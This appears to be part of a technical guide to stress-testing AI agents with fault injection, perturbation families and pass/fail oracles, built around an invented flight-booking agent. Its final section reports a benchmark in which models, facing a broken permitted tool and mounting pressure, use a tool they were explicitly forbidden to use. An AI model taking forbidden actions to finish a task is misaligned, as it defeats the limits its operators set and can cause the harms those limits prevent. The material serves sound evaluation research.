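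### Faults, interruptions and other people's work

The grid covers what the agent reads before it acts but not the results of its tool calls, so those need their own families of perturbation. Tool faults can be loud, producing an error such as a timeout, or quiet, returning a result that looks normal but is wrong, such as yesterday's price.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) based the types of noise in *AgentNoiseBench* on logs of real conversations between users and agents, keeping the types that were both common and damaging. User noise includes ambiguous requests, contradictions, redundant information, changes of topic, and questions that probe the limits of what the agent knows. Tool noise includes failed calls, incomplete results, wrong results, misleading remarks and redundant data.

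One of their examples resembles the booking agent. A customer asks how many suitcases she can bring, and the clean tool result is an economy booking with one bag. In some noisy versions, the tool instead returns a "service unavailable" error, a record without the cabin class, or a first-class booking with three bags. Another version adds a note that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra bags without fees, and the last surrounds the answer with timestamps and log numbers.

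Noise in tool results generally hurt performance more than noise from users. On a set of customer-service tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded 81% of the time without noise, 72% with user noise and 61% with tool noise. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can often use general knowledge to interpret a clumsy request, but can't reconstruct a booking record it never received. Their finer comparisons need some caution because, on one set of questions, three models have identical scores under every type of noise, which looks like a copying error.

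The types of disturbance come from ordinary use, but Wang and colleagues used a language model to write the individual disturbances. They tuned its instructions to reduce a strong reference agent's performance as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. This is closer to an attack than to a random draw, so the average 20.8% drop in accuracy they report across 24 models is probably larger than ordinary noise would cause.

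Agents that work through a screen also have to deal with interruptions. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 152 tasks in eight Android phone apps. It interrupted the tasks with low-battery warnings, lost connections, app crashes, permission requests and prompts such as "update now". Each interruption appeared when certain words were on the screen, rather than at a random moment, and the agent's response could change what happened next. For instance, if the agent refused a map app permission to use the phone's location, the app closed. The success rate fell by 17.5 points on average.

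A tester who includes only pop-ups with a "Close" button would learn very little about recovery. Many of the pop-ups that Chen and colleagues used had this button, and the agents usually pressed it and carried on. Chen and colleagues then removed the button, so that the agent had to install an update and find its way back. Of the tasks it could do without interruptions, one model solved 96% when the button was there but only 41% when it wasn't. For another model, the figure fell from 82% to 9%.

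The booking agent calls its tools directly and never sees a pop-up, but its login session could expire halfway through the task. Chen and colleagues describe a crash with a similar effect. GPT-4o reopened the crashed app, returned to the search page and pressed the search button without retyping its search term, apparently because its history showed that it had already typed it. If the booking agent's session expires and the seat hold is lost, its history will still show a successful hold.

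Finally, someone else may be working on the same system. *ENVS* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces OSWorld-Noisy, which builds on an existing set of desktop computer tasks and has 153 small programs that generate disturbances. Of these, 45 imitate a person doing other work on the same computer, such as taking notes or browsing folders. Another 99 produce notifications, dialogs and similar interruptions, and nine interfere with the window the agent is using, for example by pushing it aside or covering part of it. Many of the programs randomise their details, so each can produce many different events.

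In their final tests, however, each of the 300 tasks got a single fixed disturbance, the same for every model. The model they started from solved 22.7% of the tasks without disturbances and 20.3% with them, a difference of about seven tasks. The disturbances may simply have been mild, but the scoring would also hide some of their effect, because a task counted as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded. If a disturbance cut each attempt's chance of success from 50% to 25%, the chance of solving the task would fall only from 99.6% to 90%.

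### Keeping the perturbed task fair

A failed perturbed run counts against the agent only if the agent could have succeeded. Xu et al. and Zhou et al. both set rules to ensure that success remains possible, and a tester can check many of these rules without a language model.

Each perturbation should make only one change, because that makes failures much easier to trace. A program can compare the clean and perturbed files character by character and reject a perturbation that alters anything outside its target. Xu and colleagues apply this rule to whole targets, so one perturbation can contain several edits. In one of their runs, the carried-over notes named a folder that didn't exist, a search service that wasn't available and the wrong tool for opening documents, but the wrong final answer came from another change in the same notes.

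Adding material to a task can unintentionally change more than the factor being tested. APEX-Agents has no earlier conversations, so Xu and colleagues had a language model invent one for each task and then perturb it. A run with an error in the invented conversation differs from a run with no earlier conversation in both the error and the conversation itself. For a fair comparison, the clean run should include the same conversation without the error.

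The goal must also stay the same. For the booking agent, the tester can write down the expected final state before making any perturbations: a Friday ticket, one charge, and no leftover seat holds. A perturbation that changes the correct final state belongs in a different family, with its own check.

Each perturbation must leave at least one way to complete the task. To check this, the tester can write a short script that makes the eight calls, retries after errors, and runs against each perturbed version of the booking system. If the script can't get a Friday ticket, the perturbation is unfair. Even if it succeeds, the agent may have no way to find the successful path. For example, a script written by someone who knows the real price will succeed despite a false one. In Wang and colleagues' suitcase example, an agent that receives the record with three bags has no reason to doubt it, and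 may have no other source for the right number.

The path also has to fit within the limits on steps and time. OSWorld-Noisy schedules its disturbances so that the agent has enough steps left to recover. If each of the booking agent's calls failed on its first three attempts, the task would take 32 calls, well over its limit.

The perturbation must also not affect the grader. It is easy to check that the grader's files haven't changed, but the grader also needs correct data. If it reads the booking through the same injector as the agent, a fault intended for the agent can make a successful run look like a failure. The grader should therefore read the simulated booking system directly.

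OSWorld-Noisy (Zhou et al.) adds three constraints to prevent sabotage. A disturbance can't send keystrokes or clicks to any window it didn't open. Otherwise, the simulated person could type into the agent's document, and the agent would be blamed. The disturbance also can't touch any file the grader uses, and the agent must be able to recover from it within a few ordinary actions. For the booking system, a simulated colleague could work on other customers' bookings but not on this one. Another customer could take the last seat on one of the three Friday flights, as long as the other two stayed available.

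### Letting one model check another

Some of these checks need judgement, such as whether a reworded request still means the same thing. People can check a few dozen perturbations, but having them check thousands is expensive. Xu and colleagues instead used a second language model that had not written any of the edits. It received the clean task, the edit and the grading instructions, and judged separately whether only one target had changed, whether the goal was the same, whether the task was still solvable and whether it would still run. An edit that failed any of these four checks went back for a new attempt. The benchmarks' own programs checked things like file formats where they could.

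Having a second model check the perturbations is better than letting the first model approve its own work. But language models learn from similar text and can make the same mistakes. If neither model knows that a certain fare can't be changed within 24 hours of departure, both will accept a perturbation that makes the task impossible. Xu and colleagues don't name the model that did the checking. They also don't report how often it rejected a candidate, or whether people reviewed a sample of its decisions, so the share of unfair perturbations in their results is unknown.

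Even a fairly good checker lets some impossible perturbations through. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of candidates make the task impossible, and that the checker catches 80% of these without rejecting any fair ones. Out of 100 candidates, it accepts 80 fair ones and four impossible ones, so nearly 5% of the accepted perturbations are impossible. Replacing rejected candidates with new ones doesn't lower this share, because the new ones contain the same mixture. An agent that otherwise succeeds 90% of the time would lose about four points to impossible tasks alone, compared with a total average drop of 6.6 points on Toolathlon.

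A tester can estimate the share of unfair perturbations by having people review a random sample of the accepted ones. If they review 60 and find none that are unfair, the true share is probably below 5%. The perturbed runs that every model failed are also worth reading, because every model will fail an impossible task.

### When the right result should change

Most of the families described so far should not change the final result. After a timeout, a misspelled city or a story about a wedding, the customer should still end up with a Friday ticket and one charge. Other families should change the steps the agent takes, or the result itself.

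Missing information can do either. If the customer doesn't name the day, the agent should ask. Xu and colleagues keep the correct answer unchanged in such cases and have the simulated user supply the missing detail only when the agent asks. If the agent correctly guesses "Friday", the run should arguably still fail, because the same guess would be wrong for other customers. But if the missing detail is in the customer's booking record, the agent should look it up rather than waste her time with a question. The tester has to decide for each family whether a question is necessary, acceptable or a mistake.

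In some situations the right action is to wait or to hand over to a person. Yang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Robust*, found seven common problems in 5,318 recorded sessions of people using websites and desktop programs, including slow pages, unexpected login screens and CAPTCHAs. They added two actions, waiting and asking a human to step in, to the usual clicking and typing. However, their test uses fixed screenshots. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent in such a test gets the correct next screenshot even after a mistake, so its mistakes have no consequences.

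A tester can also design a perturbation that makes the original goal impossible. If other customers take every seat on all three Friday flights, the best result is a valid Thursday ticket, no charge, and a message explaining that the Friday flights are full. The check for a Friday ticket would fail every honest agent and reward one that forced a booking through. Reporting a single success rate for this family and the timeouts would therefore count good behaviour as failure.

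### Breadth against realism

With a budget of 240 perturbed runs, a tester can give twelve families 20 runs each or four families 60 runs each. More families catch more kinds of failure, but the results for each are less precise. The tester also has to decide how closely the families should resemble conditions in deployment.

The grid makes the tester consider parts of the agent's input that a list of past incidents might omit, but its edits can be artificial. Xu and colleagues told their generator to write text that a careless agent would follow and a careful one would question, and they banned phrases such as "I think" and "double-check". Customers do write things like "I think it was Thursday", which an agent can take as a hint to check, so an agent that fails on edits without such hints might do better with real customers.

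Families taken from logs are more realistic, but they contain only events that have already happened and been recorded. Quiet faults, such as a wrong price, are especially likely to be missing because nothing in a log marks them as errors. Some researchers instead choose families using their own judgement. Over 70% of the interruptions in D-GARA involve the network or the phone's resources, such as its battery, because Chen and colleagues consider these the most common.

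An artificial perturbation can still expose a real bug, as random characters did for the UNIX utilities, and one failure is enough to justify a closer look. But the success rate becomes hard to interpret, because an average over twelve families gives each the same weight, whether users encounter it daily or never. On Toolathlon, leaving out essential information caused a much larger loss than any other family, so the average loss in real use would depend heavily on how often users do that. Reporting each family separately avoids this problem.

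For the booking agent, a reasonable approach is to start with known incidents, including the failures in the clean runs, and then use the grid to find gaps. In one of the two clean failures, the agent booked the Friday of the following week, so the tester adds a family that varies how the customer describes the date. A disturbance that is rare but could charge someone twice also deserves a place. The first set might look like this (all details are invented):

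| Family | What it changes | What it leaves alone | Right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | One of the eight calls returns a timeout error | A retry works, and no call takes effect twice if the agent checks first | Friday ticket, one charge |
| Short list | The flight search loses the end of its list | At least one suitable Friday flight | Friday ticket, one charge |
| Old price | The pricing tool returns yesterday's price | The seat hold shows the current price, which is within the customer's limit | Friday ticket, with the current price in the confirmation |
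| Date wording | The customer writes "this Friday", "in four days" or the date | The day she means | Friday ticket, one charge |
| Missing day | The customer asks for "a later flight" | She answers "Friday" if the agent asks | A question, then a Friday ticket |
| False description | The seat-hold tool's description promises 24 hours | The result of the hold gives the real expiry time | Friday ticket, paid for while a hold is valid |
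| Sold out | Other customers take every Friday seat | The Thursday ticket stays valid | Thursday ticket, no charge, and an explanation |

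## Placing perturbations at random: where, when, how often and for how long

A perturbation family defines what can go wrong in a test of the booking agent, but the tester still has to decide where in the run a fault occurs, how many faults there are and how long they last. After a timeout, the agent can safely repeat a flight search, but repeating a payment may charge the customer twice. A timeout on a single call tests only whether the agent retries, so the tester needs a longer fault, such as a payment service that stays down all day, to test whether it stops retrying.

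### Inside the injector

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built an injector called MCP-Injector for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It goes through four steps at every call. For the booking agent's seat hold, they might look like this:

1. Observe: the injector reads the tool's name and the arguments of the call.
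2. Decide: it checks whether an earlier fault is still active. If not, it draws a number from a seeded generator to determine whether a new fault begins, and which one.
3. Act: it passes the call on unchanged, delays it, returns an error, or alters the booking system's reply.
4. Record: it writes the call, the fault and the altered reply to a log.

The injector can make the payment time out by blocking the call or by letting it through and discarding the reply. The agent sees the same timeout message in both cases. A retry is harmless if the call was blocked, but if the reply was discarded, the customer has already paid and a careless retry charges her again. In MCP-Injector, explicit errors and hung calls stop the request before it reaches the tool, so neither can cause a double charge. Testers who want to check for double charges have to add the discarded-reply fault separately.

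The injector should also sit between the tools and the scaffold's retry code. If it sits between the retry code and the model, it turns a successful call into an error after the retry code has finished, so the test bypasses the scaffold's error handling.

A log should include both the original reply and the altered one. AgentChaos, an open-source injector that Gou Tan and colleagues released in 2026, stores both for each call, along with a flag showing whether a fault took effect. The agent must not see this information. MCP-Injector adds a header to altered replies so that logging software can recognise them. If a scaffold copied that header into the model's input, it would reveal the test.

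### Tools, model or environment

An injector at the tool boundary, between the scaffold and the tools, can make any one tool fail, respond slowly or return a wrong value. It changes only what the agent reads. If it removes a Friday flight from the search results to imitate a full plane, the seat-hold tool will still accept that flight, whereas a flight that is really full would show as full in every tool. Testers sometimes want this kind of contradiction, as with the outdated price.

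Changing the simulated booking system avoids the problem. If another customer takes the last seat, the search results, the price and the seat hold are all consistent with that change. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark that compares different interfaces between agents and computer networks, injects all its faults into the underlying system. It freezes a machine, drops data packets or has another program change shared data, and then measures how the effect reaches the agent through each interface. Making an operation fail 10% of the time at every interface would miss any protection that one interface provides and another lacks.

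The tester has less control over what the agent experiences, however. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced low-level faults into 3,600 runs of systems in which several agents exchange messages. In 36% of these runs, the messages showed none of the symptoms the study tracked. A fixed delay produced a late message in 58% of cases and a timeout in the other 42%. Corrupted packets mostly had no visible effect, presumably because ordinary network software detects damaged data and resends it.

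AgentChaos works at a third position, the interface between the scaffold and the model's provider. It intercepts the model's replies and can replace them with a server error, empty them, garble them or cut them off at 30% of their length. No injector at the tool boundary can produce these failures. AgentChaos does not change the tools' results or the bookings.

The injector can also change the arguments of a tool call that the model has written, which makes the result harder to interpret. If the call specifies Friday and the injector changes this to Saturday, the agent hasn't made the mistake, although a careful agent might detect it from the tool's reply. This resembles the random hops in Q\*bert, which could throw even a perfect player off the pyramid.

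| Position | Failures it can produce | Failures it can't produce |
|---|---|---|
| Between scaffold and tools | Errors, delays and wrong values from a chosen tool | Cut-off model replies, or a full flight that looks full to every tool |
| Between scaffold and model provider | Provider outages, cut-off or empty model replies, garbled tool calls | Wrong tool results, or changes to the bookings |
| Inside the booking system | Full flights, lapsed seat holds, an outage that affects several tools | Cut-off model replies, or one tool that misreports a correct record |

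For the booking agent, the injectors for timeouts, short lists and old prices belong at the tool boundary, and the injector for sold-out flights belongs in the booking system. The perturbation families that change the customer's wording or a tool's description need no injector, because the tester can make those changes before the run starts.

### A chance at every call

The simplest schedule gives every call the same independent chance of a fault. With a 10% chance and eight calls, the probability of at least one fault is

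$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^8 \approx 57\%.$$

The other 43% of the "perturbed" runs are therefore clean. About 38% contain exactly one fault, and 19% contain two or more.

When faults are placed at random, some runs receive none, and including those runs in the average makes the faults look less damaging. Suppose the agent succeeds in 90% of runs without a fault and 60% of runs with at least one (invented numbers). If about 43% of runs receive no fault, the overall success rate is about 73%. That is a drop of 17 points, although the faults lowered the success rate by 30 points in the runs they reached.

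Longer tasks also encounter more faults, as *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) notes about its own schedule, which varies the chance of a fault per tool step from 0 to 50%. The same applies when one agent makes more calls than another on the same task. An agent that checks its work and makes 12 calls instead of eight encounters at least one fault in 72% of runs. It may score lower than a hastier agent simply because its extra calls exposed it to more faults.

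To avoid this, the tester can plan exactly one fault per run. For the timeout family, the generator picks one of the eight stages and applies the fault to the first call at that stage. If the picks are independent, there is about a 30% chance that at least one stage gets no fault in 24 runs. It is better to list every stage three times and shuffle the list, which gives each stage three runs in random order. However, this schedule never produces combinations of faults, such as a payment timeout followed by a failed attempt to look up the booking.

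### Brief faults and lasting ones

Iannillo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of persistence. A permanent fault affects every call until someone repairs it, a transient fault affects only one call, and an intermittent fault recurs in bursts.

How long a fault lasts can determine whether a test exercises the agent's retry code or its model. Suppose the booking agent's scaffold automatically retries a failed call twice. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of failing, all three attempts fail only once in 1,000 calls, and a failure reaches the model in fewer than 1% of runs. Such a test mainly checks the retry code. If the seat-hold service stays down, retries don't help, and the model has to decide whether to wait, ask for help or tell the customer that her Thursday ticket is unchanged.

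Bursts fall in between, and a simple model with two states can generate them. At each call, a working tool becomes faulty with probability $a$, and a faulty tool recovers with probability $d$. In the long run, the tool is faulty for a share

$$\frac{a}{a+d}$$

of calls. With $a = 1/30$ and $d = 3/10$, this share is 10%, the same as in the independent schedule. But the faults now arrive in bursts that last 3.3 calls on average, and only about 29% of eight-call runs meet one, compared with 57%. About half of the bursts last at least three calls, which is enough to defeat two immediate retries. So a tester who reports only "a 10% fault rate" has left out most of what the agent went through.

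AgentChaos offers four schedules: one fault, a fault at every call, a 30% chance of a fault per call, or faults at the first three calls. Its developers applied 65 combinations of fault and schedule to five agent systems, four of which they ran on short coding, maths and knowledge tasks. Faults at every call generally did the most harm, causing losses of up to 62 percentage points. Recovery is hard to judge from these runs, since no system can do much when every reply from its model is broken.

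On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the ranking of the systems by robustness depends on the model, according to the developers' own figures, although the developers also claim that it is identical with all four models they tested. MapCoder, a pipeline in which each stage builds on the one before, lost the most with every model, between 46 and 49 points, but the order of the other three systems varied. MAD, a system in which agents debate each other, lost more than the other two with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and less than both with GPT-5.2.

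### A fault mix from bug reports

Iannillo and colleagues took the frequency of each fault from bug reports instead of choosing it by hand. They collected 1,774 public repositories of software that provides tools through MCP and used GPT-4o to classify 57,240 discussion threads. Most threads reported no failure. After they excluded these and the unclear ones, 13,824 failures with a known type and persistence remained. Of these, 71.2% were explicit errors, 19.1% were silent faults in the content of a reply, and 9.7% were delays or calls that never returned. By persistence, 91.3% were permanent, 8.0% were intermittent and less than 1% were transient.

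They then tested two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three scaffolds on 25 tasks that required several tool calls. Each model ran every task in each scaffold with no injector, with an idle injector and with faults, using three seeds per condition, for a total of 1,350 runs. A separate model graded the answers from 0 to 10.

The average task-completion score fell by 60%, from 8.08 with the injector idle to 3.23 with faults. Few runs crashed or timed out, and the score fell by 57% even among tasks that ran to the end both with and without faults. The most common outcome, in 56% of runs, was a finished answer of much lower quality.

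The way the injector used the mix makes the drop less surprising. It drew a fault at the first tool call of a run, and a permanent fault then affected every later call to every tool. Roughly two thirds of the draws were permanent explicit errors. In those runs no tool ever worked, so the agent could only answer from memory or admit that it was stuck. In one run about maps, the agent reported that it couldn't use the search tool and offered to try another approach, and it scored zero on every measure. If the booking agent faced the same fault, it could never change a flight, and the test would break the rule that a perturbed task must leave a way to succeed.

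Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that bug reports also over-represent lasting faults. A developer can reproduce and report a permanent error, but few people report a timeout that disappeared on the second attempt. The researchers therefore describe their mix of faults as a stress test, not an estimate of how often tools fail.

The mix also has a problem with intermittent faults. Iannillo and colleagues planned to use the two-state model above, with the long-run share of faulty calls equal to the share of lasting faults that reports described as intermittent. For delays, that was 51 out of 208, or 25%. But the number of reports about intermittent delays isn't evidence of how many calls each delay affects. The finished injector used the values differently, and an active intermittent fault affected each call with a probability of at most 10%. As a result, although intermittent faults had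 8% of the weight in the mix, they made up only six of the 1,905 faults that took effect.

#### The larger model and the smaller one

The study's title states that scale "does not purchase fault tolerance". The experiment found no sign that the 120B model kept a larger share of its fault-free score than the 20B model. But the interval for the difference runs from 39 percentage points in one direction to 37 in the other, so it does not rule out a substantial advantage for either model. Both models also come from the same family, so the comparison provides little evidence about models from other families.

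With faults, the 120B model finished 91.1% of its runs and the 20B model 95.6%. About half of this gap was also present when the injector was idle. Of the 120B model's 20 unfinished runs, 18 hit the 50-minute time limit. Both models ran on the same desktop computer, where a larger model is presumably slower, so the gap may partly reflect the hardware. When the 120B model finished, its answers scored slightly higher than the 20B model's, 3.68 against 3.26.

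The choice of scaffold may matter more. LangChain lost almost a point less than the other two scaffolds, but the evidence is weak, and one of those two made far more calls and encountered nearly four times as many faults. Agents on all three scaffolds tended to treat each error as temporary, retrying with slightly different arguments or switching tools. In the reasoning that Iannillo and colleagues examined, the model never identified a fault as permanent.

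### Runs in which nothing fired

A planned fault fires only if the run reaches the point where it is set to take effect. Of the 450 runs with faults switched on, 55 had no fault. Those runs scored 6.93 on average, compared with 2.72 for the other 395. Excluding the 55 runs increases the drop in score from 60% to 67%.

Both figures are correct, but they describe different groups of runs. The 60% is the effect of switching the injector on, including the 55 runs in which no fault occurred. The 67% covers only runs with at least one fault, and the agent's behaviour helped determine which runs those were. In 26 of the 55 runs without a fault, the injector drew an intermittent fault that never fired. In the other 29, the agent made no tool call. One agent converted units from memory and scored 9.3 out of 10, although the task was meant to use a conversion tool.

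Leaving out runs in which no fault occurred can bias a comparison between agents. Suppose one agent answers easy questions from memory, while another always calls a tool. Leaving out those runs removes easy questions from the first agent's results but not from the second's, so the first agent looks more fragile even if both handle faults equally well.

For the booking agent, the bias could go the other way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 100 clean runs, 95 reach payment and 90 succeed. In 100 runs with a planned payment timeout, 95 again reach payment, but only 71 succeed, so the timeout has lowered the success rate by 19 points. If the tester drops the five timeout runs that never reached payment, the success rate for the timeout group rises to 75%, and the drop appears to be only 15 points. The drop looks smaller because the tester has removed five runs that would have failed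 anyway from the timeout group, but has kept the five clean runs that also never reached payment.

In the control runs, the idle injector draws faults as usual and logs where each one would have fired, but triggers none of them. The tester can then compare runs in which the payment timeout fired with control runs in which it would have fired. This comparison is fair because the agent faces the same conditions in both groups up to that point. In the example, it shows a drop of 20 points, from 95% to 75%, for customers who reach payment.

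When the agent has little influence over whether the fault fires, the difference is small. Zhou and colleagues scheduled 16,200 faults in messages between agents, and 15,882 reached their target. They excluded the other 318 runs, or 2%. Giving both numbers lets readers judge how much the exclusion could matter. For each family, a tester should report how many faults were planned, how many fired, and the success rate both for all runs and for runs where the fault fired.

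The mix of faults that fire can also differ from the mix the tester specified. In MCP-Injector, a permanent fault that replaced about a third of the words in a reply had a weight of 12.5% but made up 28.9% of the faults that fired. Agents often stopped using tools after an explicit error but kept calling them after a wrong reply that looked normal, and each new call added another fault to the log.

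### How the mix changes the question

Rabanser and colleagues chose their mix of faults by hand: 30% timeouts, 25% server errors, 20% rate limits, 15% network failures and the remaining 10% other faults. At least 90% of these faults are loud. In MCP-Injector's mix, 19.1% of the faults are quiet content faults, and over 90% of all faults are permanent.

Most models that Rabanser and colleagues tested lost little of their score, whereas those in MCP-Injector's experiment lost 60%. The models, tasks and scoring also differed, so the mix of faults can't account for the whole gap. But Rabanser and colleagues injected faults with a probability of 20%, so if each call gets its own draw, a retry works four times out of five, whereas it never works when every tool has a permanent fault. Such brief faults mostly test whether an agent can get past a temporary failure, while the mined mix, as MCP-Injector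 applied it, mostly tests what the agent produces when its tools stay broken.

*AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations, which on average passed 92% of tests with faults in tool execution but only about 48% of tests with faults in data quality. If the same agents passed 48% of tests with quiet faults and 92% of tests with all other faults, they would score 92% on a mix of loud faults, 84% on MCP-Injector's mix and 70% on an even split of loud and quiet faults. A company could therefore raise its agent's score from 70% to 92% by changing only the mix of faults.

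Quiet faults also produce failures that are harder to notice. Zhou and colleagues found that 21% of failures came without immediate warning. For messages that had lost part of their content but still looked valid, the figure was 76%.

For the booking agent, the tester can keep equal numbers of runs per family to learn about each one. To estimate the failure rate in real use, they can weight the families by how often the airline's logs record each fault. Quiet faults, which logs tend to miss, need a separate estimate, for example from a sample of prices checked by hand. The tester can change the weights later without new runs, as long as they have kept the results for each family separate.

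### Early faults and late faults

Zhou and colleagues also compared the same fault at different moments. In their simplest workflow, a planner sends a request to a worker. The worker gathers information through its tools and hands evidence to a verifier, which passes it on for the final decision. In another, a supervisor replaces the planner, verifier and final decision-maker. A third adds a direct route from the worker to the final decision. The injector suppressed one of three messages: the request to the worker, an observation from a tool, or the evidence the worker hands over.

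The table shows how often runs with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded on website administration tasks. It includes only tasks that the system completed when no message went missing.

| Workflow | Request lost | Observation lost | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One route | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Supervisor | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Two routes for evidence | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

An early loss was often harmless here because the worker was still using its tools and could fetch the information again. Zhou and colleagues traced what happened after an observation was lost in 110 runs of the first two workflows. In 82 runs, the system later received another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 runs received no further table, and all of them failed. Once the evidence was on its way to the verifier, the worker made no more tool calls, so nothing replaced a lost message.

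However, early faults aren't always milder. In three of the four other sets of tasks, no run recovered from a lost request or observation, because the agents never tried to obtain the information again. Recovery depends on whether the agent still has a way to get the missing information and uses it. After losing a search result, the booking agent needs only to search again, but after losing a payment reply, it has to fetch the booking again to see whether the ticket has changed. If the tester combines the results for all eight stages, the easy recoveries can hide a serious weakness at payment.

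The position of the faults also affected which workflow succeeded most often. Across all faults in the main experiment, the workflow with two routes succeeded 53% of the time and the others only about 3%. But five of the six types of fault affected the evidence, and the injector could reach only one of the two routes. When the request or the observation went missing, the success rates of the three workflows differed by less than one percentage point in matched runs across all the tasks. In a smaller follow-up, a fault that affected every route caused all 18 runs of the two-route workflow to fail. The second route is an advantage when the fault leaves it intact, and the tester had ensured that it usually would by choosing in advance where to place the faults.

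### What a seed can repeat

Two runs with the same seed can test different faults, because the seed fixes the numbers that the injector draws but not which call gets each number. Suppose the injector draws one number per call, and the sixth number triggers a timeout. In the first run, the sixth call is the seat hold, so the seat hold times out. In the second run, the agent searches for flights twice instead of once, so the sixth call is the price request. The price request times out, and the seat hold gets the seventh number and works.

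Iannillo and colleagues therefore promise only partial repeatability. Their injector makes the same decisions given the same seed and the same history of tool calls by the agent, but complete runs still vary because the models and the grader do.

The tester can make the faults more stable by tying each random draw to a label instead of its place in the sequence. A label such as "trial 12, seat hold, first attempt" always gives the same number, however many searches came before. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators* similarly uses a seed that depends on the task, trial, recovery attempt and step number, among other things. Because the seed includes the step number, one extra call can still shift the faults that follow. The seed also depends on the method under test, so two methods could get different faults in the same trial, even though the study aims to compare methods under matched faults.

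Faults in the environment can follow the simulated clock instead. A seed might schedule an outage of the seat-hold service between the fourth and sixth minute of every run, whatever the agent does. *ANI-Gamut* similarly replays its seeds in the shared network so that every interface faces the same underlying conditions. In the seat-hold example, a fast agent may still finish before the outage starts while a slow one runs into it, so whether the agent meets the fault is part of the result.

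Reusing a seed may not reproduce a fault, however the calls are labelled. The agent may skip the call where the fault occurred, or it may search for a different date, which changes the wrong reply if the injector builds it from the original. To investigate a particular failure, the tester therefore needs a log of the fault that includes its position and the original and altered replies. They can then, for example, inject the same timeout at the same stage in 20 new runs and see how often the agent fails.

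## Judging a run when there is no single right output

To count how often the agent fails after a payment timeout, the tester needs a rule for telling failures from successes. In an invented run that is difficult to judge, the payment goes through, but the injector discards the reply and returns a timeout error. The agent calls the payment tool again and gets a receipt. The customer receives the Friday ticket she wanted and a polite message confirming that she paid €60, but her card has been charged €60 twice.

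In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a test passes or fails. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) describes programs that have no oracle, or for which working out the right answer would take too much effort. A climate simulation is an example, because people run it to get an answer they don't already have.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines an oracle $D$ as a function that takes a record of what the tester did and how the system responded, and returns true or false. The paper compares $D$ with an imaginary oracle $G$ that is always right. $D$ is sound if $D(a) \Rightarrow G(a)$ for every record $a$, so everything it passes is correct. It is complete if $G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$ for every $a$, so it passes everything that is correct. In the terms of *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*,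 an unsound oracle misses failures and an incomplete one raises false alarms. Oracles generally can't be both sound and complete, so testers need to know which mistakes theirs will make.

The simplest oracles check for obvious signs of trouble, such as a crash. Miller and colleagues needed only this kind of oracle to test UNIX utilities. The double-charge run ends normally, so such an oracle would pass it.

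Agents make the problem harder because they can do the same task correctly in many ways. The booking agent can choose any of three Friday flights, read the fare rules before or after searching, and word the confirmation however it likes. Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable* that even human labellers may disagree about what is correct when outputs are this open-ended.

A perturbation can also change the right answer or the right steps. For example, the right answer changes when the Friday flights sell out. After a payment timeout, it makes sense to look up the booking again, which would be pointless in a clean run.

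### Checking the final state

For the booking agent, a natural starting point is a program that reads the simulated booking system after the run. The program ignores which path the agent took and how it worded its messages, but can only catch mistakes in the parts of the system that it checks.

In one travel task in *ReliabilityBench*, the agent has to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a passenger called Bob. A run passes Gupta's check if there is a confirmed reservation in Bob's name on the cheaper of two flights. An agent that also booked the expensive flight or charged Bob twice would still pass.

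A stricter check compares the whole booking system before and after the run and rejects any change that isn't on a list of allowed changes. For the flight change, the list would include moving the ticket to one of the three Friday flights, one charge at the agreed price, and a message to the customer. The second charge isn't on the list, so the run fails, even if nobody thought of double charges when they wrote the check. The check will cause some false alarms at first, for example when a careful agent adds a harmless note to the customer's record.

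Even this check misses actions that leave no trace in the final state. An agent might open another customer's booking to see how someone handled a similar change. It might also charge the customer twice and refund one payment, which the check would miss if it compared only her balance.

### Conditions that must hold throughout the run

An invariant is a condition that must hold in every run, whatever path the agent takes. Let $p$ be the price the customer accepted and $c_t$ the total the airline has taken from her by step $t$, minus any refunds. A useful invariant is

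$$c_t \le p \quad \text{for every step } t.$$

In the double-charge run, $c_t$ rises from €60 to €120 at the second payment, so the run breaks the invariant at that step. The tester can see where the run went wrong even if a later refund reverses the extra charge.

An alternative invariant, "the agent calls the payment tool at most once", would fail this run too, but it would also fail an agent that safely retried a blocked call. It's usually better to write invariants about effects, such as the charges in the booking system, than about tool calls.

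An agent that does nothing never breaks this invariant, so the tester still needs the check on the final state.

### Reaching the goal by forbidden means

When a tool breaks, an agent may try a workaround that is forbidden. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) studied this in 12 models, using simulated tools and 979 scenarios in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical security. Each scenario offers two tools for the same task, but the instructions forbid one by name and describe the harm it would do.

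The permitted tool returns an error every time, and the agent learns that the error comes from the service behind the tool, not from its request. The agent has up to 12 turns to respond. If it hasn't used the forbidden tool by then, it receives 12 increasingly forceful messages, for example about deadlines or financial losses, and has up to 12 more turns after each.

This is effectively a permanent fault in one tool, and the right response is to stop and report the problem. Before the forceful messages began, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios on average. By the end, the average was 46.9%, with individual models ranging from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only the forbidden tool could complete the task, so a check for task completion would have given Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest success rate and o3 the lowest.

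The cause of this behaviour is less clear. The permitted tool never worked, so there is no baseline for how often the models would have chosen the forbidden tool if it had. Before choosing the forbidden tool, the models tried the permitted one about three times on average, which suggests that the errors played a part.

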